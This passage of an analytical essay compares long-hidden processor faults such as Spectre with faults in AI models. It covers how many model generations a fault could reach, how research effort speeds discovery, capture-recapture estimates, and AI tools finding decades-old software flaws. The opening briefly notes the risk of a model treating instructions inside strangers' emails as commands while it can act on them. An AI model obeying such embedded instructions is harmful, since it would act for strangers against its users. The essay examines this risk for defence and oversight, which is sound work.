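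The processor leak became more dangerous when browsers and cloud companies began running strangers' code on shared machines. Something similar is already happening to language models. A model that confused instructions with data did little harm when it only wrote text for the person typing, but the same confusion matters far more when the model reads strangers' emails and can send replies or delete files. A failure that developers reasonably accept today may therefore become serious when people use the same model in a new way.

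### How many generations a fault can reach

The number of generations a fault affects is the time it stays hidden divided by the time between generations. At two years per generation, the 22 years before Horn's report span 11 generations of processors.

Epoch AI's data can be used in two ways to count how often one AI model succeeds another. One is to track the lead on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that this lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024. That is one change every 1.65 months over the 28 months to June 2026. The other way is to follow successive models from one company.

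| Series | Time hidden | Average time per generation | Generations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors | 22 years | 2 years (assumed) | 11 |
| Leading AI models, February 2024 to June 2026 | 2 years | 1.65 months | 14 to 15 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 2 years | 65 days | 11 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 2 years | 62 days | 12 |

At these rates, a fault in a model could persist through as many generations in two years as Spectre did in 22, though the count depends heavily on the definition of a generation. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, so a fault hidden for that year would have affected only one leading model. Intel released its 14th-generation desktop chips a year after its 13th, and at that rate 22 years would span 22 generations.

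The second row of the table is also the least like a family of processors, because successive leaders often come from rival companies and may not inherit each other's faults. The rows for single companies are better comparisons, although they rest on only four and three intervals between releases. A new version may be a lightly changed copy of the last one or a newly trained model, and outsiders can't tell which from the version number.

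### Time, releases or research effort

If finding a fault took a set number of years, releasing models quickly would let the fault spread through many more of them before anyone found it. If each release gave people another chance to notice the fault, releasing models quickly would mean people would find it sooner. If discovery depended on research effort, neither the time elapsed nor the number of releases would matter much by itself.

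Processors mostly fit the third explanation. Schneier (2018), in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, was surprised that the faults had taken 20 years to discover, and suggested that the people with the necessary skill were too busy finding ordinary software bugs. Once they turned to processors, the number of known variants rose from three to twelve between January and October 2018. Increased attention can explain this rise, whereas the age of the designs and the number of new chips changed too little in those nine months to do so.

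A simple calculation shows how much difference effort could make. Suppose a fault takes an average of 40 person-years of well-directed work to find. Two people would need about 20 years, and 80 people about six months. If a company releases an AI model every 65 days, the fault would reach more than 100 models with two people searching, but only about three with 80. The work must be well directed, though, and the Graz team at first set the right idea aside despite having the right skills.

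A new release helps reveal faults when the model can do something its predecessors could not. OpenAI's persistent model exposed a failure that work on earlier models could not have shown. When a fault is the same in every version, such as untrained tokens in the vocabulary, another release reveals little unless somebody tests it in a new way.

### What parallel discovery implies

Several teams investigated Spectre and Meltdown separately, according to Scientific American's *Meltdown and Spectre Expose the Dark Side of Superfast Computers*. When several people find the same fault at about the same time, one might conclude that few other faults remain.

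Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population. If one search finds *n*₁ faults, a second finds *n*₂, and *m* faults are in both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose two teams find 10 and 8 faults, with 4 in common. The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the teams have found 14 different faults, so about 6 remain undiscovered.

The method fails badly when applied to the January 2018 disclosures. Horn had found Spectre v1, Spectre v2 and Meltdown, and the other discoverers reported nothing beyond those three. If a second team had found *k* of them, the estimated total is 3 × *k* / *k* = 3, whatever the value of *k*. By October, nine more variants had followed.

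The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Neither was true, because the discoverers shared research and ideas and found the most accessible leaks first. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Parallel discovery is good evidence that current knowledge is now enough to find a fault, so perhaps attackers could find it too. It provides very little evidence about faults that require a different idea.

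AI tools may produce more overlap of this kind. Willison quotes an account of flaws in the programming language PHP that more than one security firm had reported by October 2026. One of the firms, Wiz, found its first flaw in August with the help of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. If many teams search with the same few models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the overlap will make the search look more complete than it is.

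### AI systems and decades-old bugs

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote in a technical post that many were ten or twenty years old and that the oldest, in OpenBSD, was 27. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions another, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. An earlier Anthropic tool had also found an old flaw in Linux. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a script that directed the tool to each of the kernel's source files in turn, a search few human experts would have the patience for.

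The ages of these flaws weaken a common objection to the case for worry, which is that experts have searched important software so thoroughly that few serious flaws can remain. OpenBSD is known for its security, yet its flaw went undetected about five years longer than Spectre did.

Anthropic's numbers are self-reported, but other people have checked some of them. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that by 22 May, independent security firms or Anthropic had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real flaws and 1,094 (62%) as serious. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,596 reports, about 7% of the number of candidates, so confirming and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

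Counts of published flaws also rose sharply. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the announcement. The count covers 21 organisations, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A later edition (Epoch AI, 2026) gives about 1,550 flaws and a ratio of more than three. Reporting habits affect these totals. Epoch AI (2026) warns that Linux raised them in 2024 and 2025 by giving numbers to thousands of routine fixes.

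The rise does not prove that Mythos was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so greater spending may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This again suggests that the amount of searching matters, and AI makes more searching affordable.

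Mozilla said in an announcement quoted by LWN (2026) that it had found no category of flaw that people could find and the model could not. It expects easier discovery to favour defenders, who can remove flaws that attackers once spent months looking for. But Epoch AI notes that the model found no entirely new classes of flaw for Mozilla. A tool that matches the best human experts may miss kinds of flaw they have not yet imagined, which before 2017 would have included Spectre. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) describes using language models to find side channels as promising but not yet systematically studied.

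For neural networks, the same tools should help first with training software. The mistakes in weight decay and loss averaging were much like other software bugs. But repairs to training software can also lag behind the discovery of a bug, as they did with loss averaging.

Faults in the trained weights are harder to find, since no line of source code contains them. AI systems can still run enormous numbers of tests, which works well when a program can recognise the failure, such as a model's inability to repeat a word. Judging whether a model would misbehave in a situation nobody has described is much harder. A judging model trained on similar data may also share the fault. OpenAI has shown that criticism written by AI helps people notice errors in a model's work, but it describes the broader hope of using more capable AI to align still more capable systems as "not yet proven".
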